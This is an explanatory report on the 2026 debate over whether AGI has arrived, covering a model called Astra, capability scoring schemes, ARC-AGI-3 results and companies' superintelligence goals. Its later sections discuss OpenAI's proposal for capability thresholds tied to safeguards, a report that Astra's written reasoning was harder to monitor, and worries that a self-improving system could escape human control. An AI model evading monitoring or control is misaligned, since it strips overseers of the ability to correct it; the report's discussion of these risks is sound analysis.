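Brockman didn't define AGI precisely. The closest he came was to describe a system that can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs. When the interviewer asked whether AGI would have to keep learning after its training, he replied that whether a model stores memories in its own parameters or in written notes is a detail. Astra can keep written notes in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, when a long job exceeds the amount of text it can handle at once, and it can search the earlier text later.

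Sam Altman was less enthusiastic. He had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, Information Age reports, though he also said it was "sort of" here, or at least close. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September.

OpenAI's results don't show that Astra meets the company charter's definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra completed 40.9% of OpenAI's internal data science tasks and scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. The launch post gives no human scores for these tests, so we can't tell whether people would do better, but a system that fails more than half of such tasks would need a lot of supervision. Anyone who calls Astra the first AGI also has to explain why Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the same week, doesn't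 qualify, since it scored 65.7 on the broadest index in the post and Astra scored 61.2.

### Scoring AGI one ability at a time

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to replace this kind of argument with a number. They define AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and capable in its thinking as a well-educated adult. To measure this, they borrowed from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human test scores rise and fall together. It gave them ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points:

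| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Storing memories means learning something new and remembering it. Retrieving them includes recalling facts without making any up, so a chatbot loses points when it invents facts.

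The equal weights were chosen to reward breadth, but adding the scores lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. That is hard to defend for memory, since an employee who forgot everything overnight would not be 90% as useful as a normal one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a stricter way of combining the same results. One strict option is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 has a zero among its scores, so its geometric mean is 0%. The paper blends a range of averages, from lenient to strict, and gives GPT-5 about 24%.

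The project's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Newer models would surely do better on reasoning and vision, but a model that scores zero for storing memories can't total more than 90%. Whether Astra's notes should earn those points is debatable. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is. But people rely on notes too, and a manager may not care where an assistant keeps its memories if it reliably uses them.

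### Why ARC Prize didn't call Astra AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a player into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation first had about 500 members of the public play, and used the median number of actions on each level as its human baseline. In its best set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain better than machines at this kind of efficiency.

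Astra's score depended heavily on the set-up. It scored 62.7% in the standard version, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning between moves and compress its history with tools that OpenAI had designed. OpenAI's launch post puts the 99.9% next to 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score comes from the standard set-up. The fair comparison, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large increase.

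ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. The foundation had also said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result. It thinks an AGI should also be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, where Astra still falls well short.

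Speaking to Information Age, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

### Gary Marcus and the moving goalposts

In December 2025, Marcus called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). When Huang announced AGI in a three-word post the following September, Marcus replied, accurately, that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

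Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-authored Hendrycks's definition of AGI, but after Huang's post he pointed to a bet with ten requirements, some of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence. The criticism is partly fair, because the requirements include Nobel-quality discoveries and prize-winning novels, which most well-educated adults can't produce. But Marcus could reject Huang's claim using Hendrycks's easier standard, since no published score on it is close to 100%.

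Marcus was more generous about Astra itself. In a "hot take" that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he said it appeared to be a genuine advance. He felt vindicated because it builds symbolic models of the world, which he has long recommended. ARC Prize did observe Astra writing down the rules of each game in a compact shorthand of its own and using that shorthand to plan. However, OpenAI has not published Astra's design, and the model may have learned to write symbols the same way it learned to write English. If so, Astra supports Marcus's view that symbols are useful but not his view that neural networks need a separate symbolic part.

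### Which disagreements are about facts

Some of these disputes are about how to define AGI, and watching Astra work in an office for a year would probably not settle them. Agüera y Arcas and Hendrycks could agree on everything the system did and still differ on whether breadth is enough or whether serious weaknesses rule AGI out. People could also still disagree about whether notes count as memory. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, has a similar objection to OpenAI's charter. She told Information Age that the phrase "economically valuable" contains a judgement about what matters and leaves out things like care and responsibility.

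The year in the office would settle other questions, which are matters of fact. These include whether high test scores carry over to messy, unfamiliar work, on which Chen and Marcus disagree, and Walsh's bet about eight-year-olds. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers a definition that employers could check, under which AI counts as AGI if you would rather hire it than a person for almost any job. He thinks AI clearly hasn't met this definition. Some people answer that the models are already intelligent enough and only lack the right software around them. Todd doubts this, and adds that if the software is missing, AGI still hasn't been reached.

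Brockman's claim is harder to test. He appealed to what "most people" would accept and how they will remember 2026 in a few years, so no result available today could prove him wrong.

### Companies aim past AGI

While people argued about whether AGI had been reached, companies were already adopting a further goal, superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence a month later, with "one goal and one product". The company said it would not sell anything else before then, yet investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim for superintelligence.

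Meta followed in June 2025 by creating Meta Superintelligence Labs. Anews reports that Meta invested billions of dollars in Alexandr Wang's data company, Scale AI, and then hired him as its first chief AI officer to lead the labs. Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, a retreat from his January 2024 pledge to open-source general intelligence.

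Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team in November 2025, nine days after a new contract with OpenAI allowed it to pursue AGI alone. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who leads the team, said he wanted "humanist superintelligence", which would stay within limits and work on particular problems, beginning with medical diagnosis. His usage is loose enough to include AlphaGo in 2016, whereas Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence would exclude a system that only diagnosed diseases, however good it was.

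The term "superintelligence" therefore has the same problem as "AGI", and companies seem to value it for some of the same reasons, including recruitment. Meta was competing for a small number of researchers, reportedly with offers worth more than $100 million.

### The qualifications of 2026

In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out three goals in *Built for broad benefit* (2026): an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They also wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. This is in tension with OpenAI's charter, which measures AGI by how much work it can do better than humans, though a company could build such a system and still choose to leave some work to people.

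Altman and Pachocki were less definite about the automated researcher than Altman had been in 2025, saying only that by March 2028 AI systems "may" do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside people. They also called for an international organisation that could, among other things, slow AI development when necessary. They didn't define AGI, but they wrote about a coming transition to a "post-AGI world", so they evidently didn't think in June that AGI had been reached.

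In November 2026, OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". It argued that people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, even if its developers had trained it perfectly to share human aims. Under the proposal, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

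OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It equals e^L, where L is the loss in the scaling laws. A loss of 2.30 gives a perplexity of about 10, which is equivalent to choosing the next token from ten equally likely ones. If the loss falls to 1.93, the perplexity falls to about 7.

Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it has weaknesses as a legal or industry standard. The result depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens, so companies would need to agree on both and keep the test text out of their training data. Training a model to reason at length can also make it much more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity, and these would have to detect such gains.

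To pass the first threshold, a company would have to show that people can monitor its models. This is demanding for OpenAI itself, which had reported when it launched Astra that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The proposal would also help OpenAI commercially. The company complained that its pause in September had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it couldn't tell whether rivals followed similar standards. A larger problem is that the statement gives no figure for any threshold or limit and doesn't name anyone to enforce them.

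### Wang's post and the Riemann hypothesis

On 22 November 2026, Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the next year would greatly affect humanity's future. The day before, a mathematician at Anthropic had claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The conjecture, proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and many mathematicians consider it the most important open problem in their subject.

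Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, quotes enough of the post to follow Wang's reasoning:

1. The Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever devised.
2. If AI can help to prove it, then AI no longer lacks intelligence. What it lacks is specialised knowledge, practical infrastructure and experiments.
3. AI research is much less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis.
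4. So AI will be able to automate AI research and become superhuman at improving itself.

Wang, who runs a laboratory with superintelligence in its name, found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system that improved itself without constraints. He criticised the "lazy thinking" that treats superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only open question, and said the industry should give people more power over their lives instead of handing society over to AI. According to The New Indian Express, he wanted companies to leave their default path. Press accounts of his post mention no specific limit.

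His argument starts from an unconfirmed result. Raj reports that mathematicians were still checking the proof on 23 November. Caution is especially sensible with this problem because Michael Atiyah, one of the leading mathematicians of the 20th century, announced a proof in 2018 that other experts did not accept. Even if the new proof is correct, it matters how much of it came from Claude rather than the mathematician.

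The third step would be doubtful in any case, because it ranks all intellectual work on a single scale of difficulty. A proof is very hard to find, but others can check it line by line, and AI systems have improved fastest on problems with checkable answers. But much of AI research is deciding which experiments are worth running, and METR and Kirgis et al. found that poor judgement was the main weakness of the models they tested on open-ended research work.
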